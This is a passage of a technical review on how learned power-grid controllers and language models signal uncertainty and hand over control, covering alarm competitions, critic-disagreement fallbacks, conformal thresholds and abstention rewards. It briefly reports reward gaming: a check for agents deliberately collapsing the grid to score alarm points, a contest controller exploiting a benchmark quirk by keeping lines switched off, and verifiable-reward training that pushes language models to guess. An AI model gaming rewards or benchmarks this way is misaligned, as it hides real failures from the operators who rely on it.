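| nov34_1 | 40 min | 64 | 10 min | −200 |
| nov34_2 | 10 min | −200 | 20 min | 42.7 |

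Each agent raised an alarm before every one of its collapses, but seven of the alarms didn't count, and six of those came exactly 10 minutes ahead. Marot and colleagues note that these collapses often followed an attack on a high-voltage line. An overloaded line trips after a little more than two five-minute steps, so an agent that waits for an overload it can't clear before raising an alarm will often give only about 10 minutes' warning.

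The alarms rarely identified the right area. Of the nine useful ones, only Xd_silly's in June has a score consistent with naming the right area. The other eight named the wrong area or more than one.

The scenario jan28_1 contains both a missed alarm and a successful one. On the third day, SupremaciaChina's agent sent an alarm 75 minutes before the grid collapsed, 15 minutes too early to count, and ran out of alarm budget. It kept issuing commands, and the long series of changes moved the grid far from its normal configuration until it collapsed. Marot and colleagues suspect that the agent chose each command for its immediate effect, without planning ahead. The agent failed by taking wrong actions, but the lack of budget, rather than confidence, prevented a second warning.

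Xd_silly's agent got through the same evening with four actions and kept the grid running until 95 minutes before the end of the week. It had saved enough budget to send an alarm 20 minutes before it failed. The alarm was 15 minutes from the ideal time and did not identify the area, so it scored 100 × 0.64 × 2/3, or 42.7.

Both agents also sent many alarms that were not followed by a collapse. Xd_silly's agent averaged 0.63 alarms a day and SupremaciaChina's 0.78, which implies about 80 and 105 alarms over the time they kept the grid running. By the competition's definition, perhaps one in 17 of Xd_silly's alarms was useful, and one in 26 of SupremaciaChina's. Some of the others may have marked real dangers that the agent then averted, but an operator would still have had to interrupt other work for each one, and would usually have found that the agent coped. The competition penalized such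 alarms only by reducing the agent's budget. SupremaciaChina's budget was below 1 for 10% of the time, and Xd_silly's for 1.5%.

Some of the good timing was luck. In dec12_2 and jan28_2, both agents sent their last alarm 35 to 45 minutes before the collapse, but Marot and colleagues think the agents would have sent another, later alarm if their budget had allowed it. They also checked whether any agent had let the grid collapse on purpose after an alarm, to collect the points for a correct prediction, and found no sign of it.

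Eight collapses are too few to rank the two agents. Five useful alarms out of eight are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 91%. The table also doesn't quite match the leaderboard, and the two may come from different runs. If each completed week counts as 100, the table's scores average 55 for Xd_silly and 41 for SupremaciaChina, compared with 52 and 31 on the leaderboard.

### What triggered the alarms

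The paper describes an alarm as a sign that the agent has low confidence in its proposed action. But by Marot and colleagues' account, the two best agents based their alarms mainly on simulation and hand-written rules, and neither used a policy network's probabilities or a critic's estimates to raise them.

Xd_silly's agent used a neural network to predict quickly how an action would change the spare capacity on each line. It used these predictions to search for combinations of up to four actions, then tested the best candidates in the simulator. A rule, rather than the network, sent an alarm only when no sequence cleared the overload and the last alarm was at least three steps old.

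SupremaciaChina's agent relied more on rules. It chose its actions by simulating 208 candidates, a list that van der Sar and colleagues say came from an earlier competitor. Its alarm rules checked for overloads and disconnected lines and required at least five steps between alarms. The team also trained a model to predict how appropriate an alarm would be at a given moment, and the agent could raise an alarm when this figure passed 70%. This model was the closest thing to a learned measure of confidence in either agent, but adding it to the rules improved the alarm score by only a few points on validation scenarios.

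The third-placed team used AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible future states. The team also used this search to raise alarms, because it reached critical states before the grid did. The team's alarm score was 29.6, close to SupremaciaChina's 31.2. The fourth and fifth teams scored 6.2 and −5.5.

An alarm from a failed search is a forecast about the grid. Like a runtime shield, it can work even when the policy is confidently wrong. But it cannot warn of an event that the simulation leaves out, and agents in this competition could not simulate future attacks unless their designers added them by hand.

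### Why an active controller's failures are harder to foresee

Marot and colleagues ran a side experiment to separate alarm quality from control quality. They attached the same alarm rules to two agents. One took no control actions, while the other, an expert agent, used many simulations to choose corrective actions. Both ran through the same 24 scenarios, this time a month long, and neither completed any of them, so each had 24 failures to predict.

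The first rule sent an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. The second version added a test from normal grid practice, in which operators check that the grid would survive losing any single component. It simulated losing each attackable line in turn, and sent an alarm if the predicted loading passed a threshold and it had not sent one recently.

| Alarm rule | Agent that does nothing | Expert agent |
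|---|---|---|
| Outage and overload | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| With simulated line losses added | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

For an agent that does nothing, a line outage together with an overload almost always leads to collapse, which can be predicted with one simulation that contains no commands. The expert agent clears many overloads, so a rule that triggers an alarm whenever an outage and an overload occur together also warns of dangers that soon pass. Suppose overloads follow outages three times a day and the agent clears nine out of ten. The rule then triggers three alarms a day, but the alarm budget allows only one and a half. About half of the alarms can't be sent, possibly including the one before the collapse.

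The expert agent's remaining failures are also different, because it has already prevented the collapses that its simulator could foresee and its actions could stop. It can still raise an alarm for collapses that it foresees but can't prevent, but not for those its simulations miss. To predict its own failure, an active agent also has to predict its next actions and the grid's response for every line the opponent might attack. Some collapses followed an attack so quickly that any alarm sent after the attack was too late.

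This explanation is plausible, but the experiment gives it only moderate support. If the first rule worked equally well for both agents, a gap as large as 14 to 10 would arise by chance about 40% of the time. The gap of 21 to 13 is stronger evidence, because one that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Both percentages assume the runs were independent, but the two agents faced the same scenarios. The researchers wrote the second rule after studying the first rule's failures and tested it on the same scenarios, which probably inflates its results. The expert agent's rise from 10 to 13 may be due to chance.

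The experiment also shows why a high rate of predicted failures is a poor measure of a controller's quality. The agent that did nothing announced 88% of its collapses, against 63% for Xd_silly's winning agent, but it had 24 collapses. Each agent left three unannounced. An operator relying on the passive agent would have had to rescue the grid in every scenario.

### Alerts about particular lines

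RTE changed the task for its 2023 competition with the Paris region, which used a grid of 118 substations and 186 lines. Agents sent alerts about particular lines instead of alarms about an area. An alert meant that the agent predicted it would fail to keep the grid running if an attack took out that line within the next hour.

This meant that agents in 2023 no longer had to predict when they would fail, which had involved guesswork in 2021 because the attacks were random. Instead, they had to judge whether they could survive an attack if it came. An agent can check this with a simulator, and RTE (2023) supplied an example agent that does so. It simulates the loss of each attackable line and raises alerts for the worst cases, much like the second rule in the side experiment.

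The new scoring considers each attack once. The default rewards in RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* depend on whether the agent had an alert in force for the attacked line when the attack came, and on whether the grid then survived for 12 steps, or one hour:

| After an attack | Alert in force | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| The grid survives the hour | −1 | +1 |
| The grid collapses within the hour | +2 | −10 |

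These numbers imply a threshold of the kind Chow worked out. If p is the chance of collapse after losing the line, an alert earns 2p − (1 − p) on average, and no alert earns −10p + (1 − p). The alert is better when p exceeds 1/7, about 14%. An agent that is 80% sure it could handle the loss should therefore still send an alert.

A warning sent only after the attack no longer counts, which rules out the late alarms behind most of the misses in 2021. But the reward is zero when no attack comes, so an agent isn't penalized for flagging a line that the opponent then doesn't attack. An operator would see all of those alerts, and this reward has no equivalent of the attention budget to limit them.

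In the competition's overall score, RTE (2023) gave operation a weight of 60%, alerts 25% and the use of renewable energy 15%. The consultancy Artelys gives the results of the three leading entries, including its own, in Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024):

| Entry | Overall | Operation | Renewables | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.1 | 61.13 |
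| Second | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.1 | 48.97 |
| Third | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

The second entry was better than Artelys' agent at both operation and renewables, so the alerts alone put Artelys ahead. (The survey by van der Sar and colleagues, however, lists another team as the winner and Artelys as second.) The alert scores can't be compared with the 2021 alarm scores because the scales differ. Better control also raises the alert score even if the alerts are no better, because an agent gains a point when it survives an attack without having sent an alert. Artelys doesn't report how many collapses its alerts anticipated, which is the figure that made the 2021 results informative.

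*Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory* describes a later agent that did better on both parts of the score when its controllers for the grid's three zones coordinated. On the 208 one-week scenarios of the 2023 data, it completed 135 weeks with an alert score of 35 when the controllers acted independently. When they coordinated, it completed 150 weeks with an alert score of 45, but it still failed in more than a quarter of the weeks.

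A separate track in 2023 moved agents to a more realistic simulator that they had not trained on. The score of Artelys' agent fell from 66.2 to 61.7, then rose to 63.3 after retraining. The track didn't score alerts, so it didn't test whether an agent's warnings remain reliable when the simulator changes. This would be the most useful test for alerts that depend on simulated line losses, because an error in the simulator can cause errors in both the controller and its warning system.

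### In the control room

Grid operators have since tried learned and other automated tools mainly as advisers. TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, uses GridOptions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes it as one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a control room. It recommends several plans for avoiding congestion over the next 24 hours, and the operators keep full control. If the tool offers nothing useful, they carry on as before, so its silence is much safer than if a controller running the grid alone went silent. A plausible but bad plan can still do harm if an operator accepts it. The paper suggests adding alerts for recommendations that the operators have not seen before. These would draw attention to unfamiliar plans but would not predict which of them will fail.

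AI4REALNET, a European research project, is developing an assistant with a warning function. Slides from AI4REALNET (2026) list an alarm function beside several reinforcement learning agents in its open-source platform, AINETUS. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that the assistant is meant to alert the operator when limits in the data prevent it from working fully autonomously. That trigger is closer to a detector for unfamiliar inputs than to a blackout prediction. According to a summary on CORDIS, the EU's research portal, the project's evaluation plan has 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios, and includes protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust. Such tests could show whether people can use a warning in the time it gives them, which the 2021 competition could only assume.

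The newest contest, the AI4RealNet challenge of 2026, no longer scores warnings. It gives 80% of the score to operation and 20% to renewable energy. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the five top-ranked entries, a controller with no learned decision rule. It proposes actions by optimisation and from prepared lists, simulates each for ten minutes, and picks the best. It completed 189 of 208 scenarios on a 118-bus grid, and the scoring gave it no reason to warn anyone in the 19 it failed. That completion rate is much higher than the 2023 agents' descendants managed, though under different rules. Some of the success may come from a quirk of the benchmark. The simulated opponent never starts an attack in a region where one of its target lines is already out of service, so the controller keeps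 one such line switched off in each region when it can, which would not protect a real grid from storms.

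## A distribution-network controller that hands over when its critics disagree

The leading agents in RTE's 2021 competition raised alarms from simulations and hand-written rules, and then stayed in control. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) tests a controller that hands over control in response to a warning from its own neural networks. The controller runs a distribution network, the part of the grid that carries power from substations to homes and businesses. Each hour it sets the output of local generators, the charging of batteries, the transformer taps, and the capacitor banks that support the voltage. Several neural networks, called critics, estimate the return from the action it proposes. If their estimates differ too much, an optimisation program chooses the settings instead.

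Most of the numerical results come from a simulated low-voltage network with 907 buses, 102 generators, 51 solar units, 13 batteries and 10 capacitor banks. Each action consists of 286 numbers. The reward is the negative of the operating cost, with a Lagrangian penalty for voltages outside the permitted band and for overloaded equipment.

### Disagreement between critics and spread within them

Zhang's critics estimate quantiles of the whole distribution of returns instead of a single expected return. For example, a critic's output for the 0.1 quantile is the return that the controller has a 10% chance of falling below. The critics form a deep ensemble, meaning that they share an architecture but start training from different random weights. Each critic also runs several times with a different random selection of its units switched off, which is called Monte Carlo dropout. Five critics with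 four runs each give 20 predicted distributions for the same state and action.

Call these distributions P₁ to P_B, and let P* be their average, which at each quantile takes the mean of the B predictions. The two kinds of uncertainty are then

epistemic = (1/B) × Σ W²(P_b, P*)

aleatoric = (1/B) × Σ Var(P_b)

W² is the squared Wasserstein distance, which is the squared difference between two distributions at each quantile, averaged over all quantiles. Var is the variance within one predicted distribution.

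As an invented example, take two critics that each predict two equally likely returns.

| Situation | Critic A | Critic B | Average P* | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing clouds, common in training | −20 or −12 | −18 or −14 | −19 or −13 | 1 | 10 |
| Heat wave, absent from training | −17 or −15 | −31 or −29 | −24 or −22 | 49 | 1 |

On the cloudy day, each critic is 1 away from the average at both quantiles, so the epistemic uncertainty is 1. The variances within the critics are 16 and 4, which average to 10. In the heat wave, each critic is almost certain of the return, but their predictions are 14 apart. Each is 7 away from the average, so the epistemic uncertainty is 7², or 49. The controller should therefore hand over in the heat wave but not on the cloudy day.

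*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) gives the more common formula, which takes the variance of the members' means as the epistemic part. That formula would give 0 for the cloudy day and 49 for the heat wave. Zhang's version gives the cloudy day 1 because it also counts disagreement about the shape of the distribution.

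Critics that learn from the same data may become nearly identical, so Zhang adds a training term that rewards them for predicting different average returns. During training, the controller also gets a bonus for trying actions on which the critics disagree. The bonus leads it to poorly understood states while mistakes are still harmless, and in the simulations it reached more distinct operating conditions than random exploration did.

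### A threshold taken from bad outcomes

The scale of epistemic uncertainty differs from one trained ensemble to another, so a value of 49 has no meaning on its own. Zhang therefore sets a separate threshold for each controller, using states that were not used to train it.

The procedure compares the controller with a reference policy that is optimal for these held-out conditions. For each state, it records how much less reward the controller earns from that point on and how much more it violates the network's limits. It keeps only the critical states, where the gap is more than three times an acceptable level, and computes the epistemic uncertainty of the controller's action in each one. The engineer chooses a missed-detection rate, and the procedure sets the threshold at the matching low quantile of these uncertainties.

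With 200 critical states and a rate of 5%, for example, ten should lie below the threshold. If the tenth-lowest uncertainty is 11 and the eleventh-lowest is 12, the threshold can be set at 12. In operation, the controller proposes an action and the critics evaluate it. If the epistemic uncertainty is 12 or more, the fallback controller takes over for that hour. Otherwise the proposed action goes ahead.

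The fallback solves an optimal power flow problem, which means finding the cheapest settings that respect the limits on voltages, lines and equipment. It uses a simplified form of the network equations that a solver can handle reliably. It plans only one hour at a time, so it does not account for the value of saving battery charge for an evening peak. A handover can therefore cost money even when it keeps the network within its limits.

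### What a 5% setting promises

A 5% setting means that the controller is expected to keep control in about 5% of the states where it would do badly, not that 5% of all hours go wrong. If it would do badly in a tenth of the 8,760 hours in a year, about 44 of those 876 hours would pass without a handover.

The setting also doesn't mean that 95% of handovers are necessary. A controller that handed over at random in 95% of all hours would meet the same target. To keep both misses and false alarms low, the score must separate good states from bad ones.

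The reasoning behind such thresholds comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past scores into error rates. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) explains it with ranks. If N past scores and one new score are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 ranks. The chance that it falls below the kth-lowest past score is therefore k/(N + 1). With 99 critical states, a threshold at the fifth-lowest score gives a miss rate of 5/100. With 19, the threshold has to be the lowest score to give the same rate. With fewer than 19, no threshold can guarantee a 5% miss rate, so the system must always hand over.

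Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, prove a bound for a very similar rule. The miss rate is at most ε + 1/(M + 1), where M is the number of unsafe examples and ε is the chosen quantile. They found that about 30 unsafe examples are enough for a 5% miss rate without excessive false alarms. In many of their tests on driver warnings and robot grasping, fewer than 1% of safe situations set off an alarm. Zhang uses the plain quantile and proves no such bound, so the exact claim applies only to the share of calibration states that the fallback covers.

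Even a proven miss rate applies to one state at a time. Luo and colleagues point out that misses can come in groups, which matters little to a driver who will face at most one collision but more to a company with a large fleet. A network operator is more like the company. The hours of a single heat wave resemble one another, so a threshold that misses the first may miss the rest. This similarity also weakens the calibration, because 240 critical states from ten bad days carry much less information than 240 from separate days. Feldman and colleagues avoid this by keeping only the first state in each failed run that a human observer judged unsafe, so their guarantee covers whole runs.

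A larger problem is that conditions in deployment may differ from those used for calibration. Zhang took the critical states only from synthetic changes to the daily profiles, such as demand surges, lost solar output and price spikes. Harm from other causes may produce less disagreement among the critics. If 30% of the harmful states in a new kind of heat wave fall below the threshold, the controller will miss 30% of them, whatever miss rate the threshold was calibrated for.

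*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a limit on such a rise in terms of the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance between the harmful states in calibration and those in deployment is 0.2, a promised 5% could become as much as 25%. According to the paper, though, estimating this distance is impractical without knowing the two distributions' densities.

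*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) describes a method that gives recent data more weight, which keeps the error small if conditions drift slowly. After an abrupt change, the method needs plenty of data from the new conditions. No such data exist in the first hour after a storm, although that may be when a handover matters most.

### Unusual days and harmful days

A simpler system could do without critics and hand over whenever its inputs look unusual. Zhang compared critic disagreement with four standard novelty detectors, which measure how far the controller's internal features are from those of ordinary days. The first column of figures is the AUROC, the chance that a random shifted episode scores higher than a random ordinary one. The other two are rank correlations between the score and the harm done, where 1 means that both put the shifted episodes in the same order.

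| Score | Detecting shifted episodes | Ranking by lost reward | Ranking by extra violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic disagreement | 0.97–0.99 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Kernel density | 0.98 | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.98 | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.97 | −0.22 | 0.04 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.97 | −0.16 | 0.08 |

All five scores detect shifted episodes about equally well. The range for critic disagreement covers ensembles of five to eleven critics, and the ensemble of seven did slightly worse than three of the novelty detectors. But only critic disagreement is clearly related to lost reward. The novelty detectors' correlations with lost reward are slightly negative, but they vary by about 0.2 between trained models, which suggests no relationship rather than a negative one.

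A day can be unusual without being dangerous. Suppose a public holiday halves demand in a pattern absent from the controller's training data. Every line has spare capacity, so almost any settings are safe. A heat wave may be equally far from the training data, but it raises demand on lines that are already near their limits. A novelty detector gives the two days the same score. The critics could all predict similarly high returns for the holiday but widely different returns for the heat wave, because a wrong command reduces the return more during the heat wave. This is a plausible reason for the gap in the table, although Zhang does not test it separately.

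The advantage is less clear for deciding when to hand over on the worst days, which matters most to an operator. Zhang also measured what share of the top fifth of episodes by each score were among the actual worst fifth. The methods gave similar results, typically 28% for lost reward and 35% for violations, compared with 20% for choosing at random. These figures vary by 16 to 20 percentage points between trained models. Critic disagreement ranks episodes better overall, but the evidence that it is better at finding the most harmful ones is weak.

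### How often the fallback takes over

Zhang then ran the complete system on held-out episodes of 24 hours each. The lowest missed-detection setting with quoted results is 10%, not 5%.

| Setting | Episodes that used the fallback | Extra violations removed | Lost reward recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% | not quoted |

The two middle columns together show how much it helps to choose episodes by critic disagreement. If the fallback runs for the whole day once it takes over, handing over a random 75.8% of episodes would remove at most about 76% of the extra violations on average. Choosing them by critic disagreement at the 10% setting removes 94%, so the choice contributes at least 18 percentage points. At the 20% setting it contributes at least 26. Moving from 10% to 20% reduces fallback use by 14 percentage points but doubles the share of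 extra violations that remains, from 6% to 12%.

A controller that hands over in three out of four episodes leaves most of the control to the fallback. The rate may be this high because the test conditions were deliberately difficult, and it would presumably be lower in an ordinary month. But in another test, the fallback was given a growing share of the shifted episodes, starting with those where the critics disagreed most, and violations kept falling as its share grew. On safety alone, this suggests using the fallback optimisation program for every shifted day. The argument for the learned controller then depends on its speed and its operating cost on familiar days, which these figures do not measure.

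### Rejecting predictions in data centres

*When Machine Learning Isn't Sure* (Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues, MLSys 2026) applies the same idea to computer systems, starting with server design. Engineers at Google need to know how much memory bandwidth a planned server will use, and a detailed simulation takes hours. The researchers trained a Bayesian neural network on data from existing servers. This kind of network gives a spread of predictions instead of one.

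| Server types in training | Tested on | Average error | Uncertainty (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz, Jade, Topaz, Opal | The same four | 8.7% | 1.2 |
| Quartz, Jade, Topaz, Opal | Amber | 47.7% | 15.6 |
| Quartz, Topaz | Jade | 12.8% | 1.9 |
| Quartz, Topaz | Opal | 11.8% | 3.4 |
| Quartz, Topaz | Amber | 56.0% | 15.0 |

Jade and Opal were as new to the second network as Amber was, but its predictions for them were fairly accurate and its uncertainty stayed low. A rule that rejected every unseen server would have discarded two useful sets of predictions. The uncertainty clearly separated Amber, the one bad case, from the other two, but it was higher for Opal than for Jade even though Opal had less error. Three unseen servers are too few to estimate how often the method would fail.

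A rejected prediction does no harm in this case, because the engineer can run the simulation or drop the design. The second case is closer to control and involves Sinan, a system that decides every second how much processor capacity to give each part of an online service. Its designers trained it on loads of up to 150 users. When Gohil and colleagues raised the load, the share of requests that missed the service's performance target rose from near zero to 5% at 200 users and more than 22% at 450.

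The system always had to make a decision, because the service would otherwise run short of capacity as users arrived. The researchers computed an interval around each of Sinan's predictions and rejected any prediction whose interval was wider than 15% of the predicted value. A simple rule then set the capacity, for example by adding 30% when processor use reached 70%. The rule ran alongside Sinan at all times, so rejecting a prediction caused no delay. Combining the two gave 2–11% fewer violations for a similar amount of capacity. A more cautious rule gave the fewest violations, but used up to three times as much capacity.

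The two studies calibrate for different errors. When Gohil and colleagues measured uncertainty as distance from the training data, they set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the training distances. This rejects about 10% of familiar inputs but doesn't limit the share of bad predictions that get through. Zhang's rule limits the misses but not the false alarms. It also needs examples of the controller performing badly, which are easy to get from a simulator but not from a real network.

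A third case, a system that sends storage requests to one of two drives, shows that rejecting more decisions can add little benefit. One distance measure flagged 5.2% of requests as uncertain and another flagged 17.3%. The system sent flagged requests to both drives and used the faster reply. The slowest one in a thousand requests became 56% faster with the first measure and 57% faster with the second. The second measure reduced the average delay by 18%, compared with 12% for the first, but it required more than three times as many duplicate requests.

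### When the critics agree and are wrong

In the heat-wave example, suppose both critics predict −17 or −15, but the true return is −60. The epistemic uncertainty is then 0, and the controller keeps control. Disagreement can reveal that at least one critic is wrong, but not an error that all of them share. The critics have the same architecture and learn from the same recorded transitions, so none of them can learn about an event missing from the records. They also share the reward, so their disagreement would not have exposed the cost-only scheduler's fault either.

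*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies neural networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that measuring disagreement does not explicitly compare new inputs with the training inputs. Disagreement works as a warning only if the networks happen to respond differently to unfamiliar inputs, which engineers have to check by experiment. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard and reports that they outperformed the alternatives at detecting unfamiliar inputs in several benchmarks. It adds that their advantage narrows once the individual networks' probabilities are well calibrated.

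That record may not carry over to data from networks such as roads or power grids. Vieira and colleagues tested ensembles of graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a network, on eight datasets. When predicting traffic speeds on roads, an ensemble of five networks had a smaller average error than a constant prediction (13.6 against 16.4), but it was so overconfident that it scored worse on likelihood. Its stated uncertainty was low almost everywhere, even far from the roads with data. On the other datasets, the ensembles beat a constant prediction but improved only slightly on a single network. Ten networks did no better than five, and the benefit of using an ensemble was no larger when the inputs shifted. The separately trained networks had converged to nearly the same function.

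A shared error can also be counted as the wrong kind of uncertainty. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) trained an ensemble on a curve with a steep section that the networks failed to fit. The data there had almost no noise, but each network counted its own errors as noise, so the aleatoric estimate rose while the epistemic estimate stayed low. If Zhang's critics made the same mistake, the controller would treat a gap in its knowledge as bad weather. It would not hand over, because only epistemic uncertainty can trigger a handover.

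*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) makes the more basic objection that disagreement mainly reflects how the networks were initialised and trained. When the training data determine the answer, the networks converge and their disagreement falls below the true uncertainty. When the data leave the answer open, the disagreement is noise from the random starting weights. In a case where the correct uncertainty can be calculated, doubling the scale of those weights makes the estimate four times as large, although the networks have learned the same thing.

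Zhang's calibration answers part of this objection. If every uncertainty is four times too large, the threshold is too, and the same states still lead to a handover. The extra training term also discourages the critics from converging. Neither measure helps if the critics agree on a particular kind of harmful state, and the correlation of 0.61 is consistent with many such states.

The tests with false data are somewhat encouraging. Zhang altered the controller's measurements in small steps, in some cases with full knowledge of its networks, and disagreement generally rose as the attack continued. But Zhang designed the attacks to make the critics predict a lower return or a higher cost. An attacker who knew the switching rule would also try to keep the critics in agreement, and Zhang did not test such an attack.

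### A fallback that uses the same readings

Even if the critics detect false data, a handover may not help. Zhang defines the fallback's action as a function of the current state. In a control room, that state comes from measurements, so false measurements can cause the fallback to choose the wrong action, as they can with a runtime shield.

Suppose the permitted voltage is between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value. The true voltage at one point is 1.04, but a false reading puts it at 0.96. The program finds that switching on some capacitors would raise the voltage by 0.03, and predicts a result of 0.99. The actual voltage rises to 1.07, above the limit. The program calculated correctly from the false reading, and its answer is trusted because it comes from the fallback.

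Critic disagreement does not distinguish false readings from a real heat wave, although they call for different responses. In a heat wave, the measurements are sound and the optimisation program can use them. If they are false, it may be safer to hold the last settings, or to let each device respond to the voltage at its own terminals, until someone has checked the sensors. The data would need an independent check before the choice of fallback.

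The fallback's model of the network can be wrong, just as a shield's simulator can. Zhang mentions that a learned controller may meet unfamiliar conditions partly because cables age and their resistance slowly rises. An optimisation program that still uses the old cable values will underestimate the voltage drop, and may predict 0.96 at the end of a street where the true voltage is 0.94. Zhang's tests change demand, sunshine, prices and sensor readings, but not the cables or the layout of the network, so they don't show how either controller would cope after a storm took out a line.

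## Training a model to fall back instead of guessing

In Zhang's distribution network, the policy always proposes an action, which goes ahead only if the critics' disagreement is below a threshold. Engineers can instead train the policy to fall back by giving it a smaller reward for stopping safely than for succeeding. Most work on this idea concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots. A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a softmax, so it is a policy in the same sense as a grid agent, with tokens in place of commands.

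### Why a long shot beats giving up

Developers often improve language models at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program checks the answers, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 3% chance of being right therefore earns 0.03 on average, while abstaining earns 0. Because any guess that might be right has a higher expected reward than abstaining, training makes guessing more likely.

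Arora, Liu and colleagues point out in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) that this leaves the user to find the errors by checking the proof, the code or whatever else the model did.

A controller has an incentive to gamble when its reward scores a safe fallback the same as a failure. Suppose a grid agent earns 1 for supplying every customer through a storm and 0 for anything less. Disconnecting one district in an orderly way earns 0, the same as a blackout. A switching sequence with a 2% chance of saving everyone has a higher expected reward, even if it blacks out the region the other 98% of the time.

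### Certainty as a by-product

This kind of training also makes a model more certain of its output. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, analyse the quantity that it maximises for a problem x, which is the total probability of the correct responses:

J = sum of π(y | x) over all correct responses y

They conclude that any optimal policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. This is slightly too strong, because a policy that divides its probability among several correct responses scores just as well. But the objective gives no credit for holding probability back from the most likely answer, and their measurements show confidence rising. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American school mathematics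 competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A measure of how far its confidence exceeded its accuracy was already high at 0.312 and rose by about a sixth, to 0.362.

Ma and colleagues also explain why a network's confidence stays high where its answer is wrong. Its scores change smoothly with its input, but the right answer can change abruptly. The three parallel lines from the earlier example can carry 300 MW in total. Suppose that at 295 MW, within the training range, the score for leaving the grid alone is 10 above the score for shedding load, which gives a probability of 0.99995. If the gap shrinks by 0.2 for each extra megawatt, it is still 8 at 305 MW. All three lines are now overloaded, and the policy leaves the grid alone with a probability of 0.9997. This failure occurs after a change of about 3%, while Hein and colleagues' theorem about high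 confidence applies only to inputs far from the training data.

Adding a reward for well-calibrated confidence improves calibration but can reduce accuracy. Ma and colleagues prove that in an overconfident model, the weight changes that raise accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration, provided that its more confident responses are more often right. Two earlier methods that combined the two aims did lose accuracy. Ma and colleagues instead have the model write a confidence figure after its reasoning, and they train the figure and the reasoning with separate rewards. The target for the figure is based partly on the share of attempts that succeeded, which is 0.375 when three of eight are right. Across five mathematics tests, the calibration error fell from 0.435 to 0.128, while accuracy matched that of ordinary GRPO.

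Retraining can also ruin a confidence measure that used to work. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation Under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests six methods of estimating confidence on a model before and after reinforcement learning taught it to use tools such as search. Four of the six became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The AUROC of one fell from 0.745 to 0.491, which is no better than chance. This suggests that engineers who retrain a controller should recalibrate its handover threshold, even if the handover mechanism is unchanged.

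When Ren and colleagues sampled the final answer five times, agreement among the samples still predicted correctness about as well after the retraining as before. A controller that picks one action per step would gain little from repeated sampling, because it only recovers the softmax probabilities. In CoinRun, an agent that relied on those probabilities asked for help at the wrong moment.

### A reward between success and error

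Arora and colleagues replace the two rewards with three: 1 for success, c for falling back and 0 for an error, where c lies between 0 and 1. If the probabilities of the three outcomes are p_S, p_F and p_E, the expected reward is

p_S + c × p_F

This training reward implements Chow's rule, so the best policy falls back whenever its chance of success is below c, but that policy is hard to reach through training.

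Ordinary policy gradient methods repeatedly adjust the weights in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. In the simplest case, the policy is a softmax over three scores, one for each outcome. The gradient for each score is the probability of that outcome times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If the policy seldom tries an outcome, the gradient for its score is small, even when its reward is high.

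Arora and colleagues prove more generally that as the probability p of any one outcome approaches 1, the gradient becomes at most a constant times 1 − p. A policy that nearly always falls back therefore receives almost no signal to do anything else. In practice the signal can disappear altogether. If the policy falls back on every attempt at a problem, all the rewards are equal, and an algorithm that compares attempts has nothing to reinforce.

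Their remedy is to maximise a different quantity:

(1 − c) × log p_S + c × log(1 − p_E)

The first term rewards success, and the second rewards any outcome except an error. The slope of log p is 1/p, which grows as p shrinks and cancels the factor that made the gradient for a rare outcome small. The table shows the calculation for c = 0.4, first for a policy that mostly fails and then for one that rarely attempts the task.

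| Success, fallback, error | Objective | Push on success | Push on fallback | Push on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 30%, 68% | Expected reward | +0.017 | +0.078 | −0.095 |
| 2%, 30%, 68% | Logarithmic | +0.605 | +0.075 | −0.680 |
| 1%, 98%, 1% | Expected reward | +0.006 | −0.002 | −0.004 |
| 1%, 98%, 1% | Logarithmic | +0.594 | −0.584 | −0.010 |

In the first state, the reward for success is two and a half times the reward for fallback, but training on the expected reward raises the score for fallback more than four times as fast as the score for success. The policy then drifts towards the second state, where the expected reward pushes it towards success about a hundred times more weakly than the logarithmic objective does.

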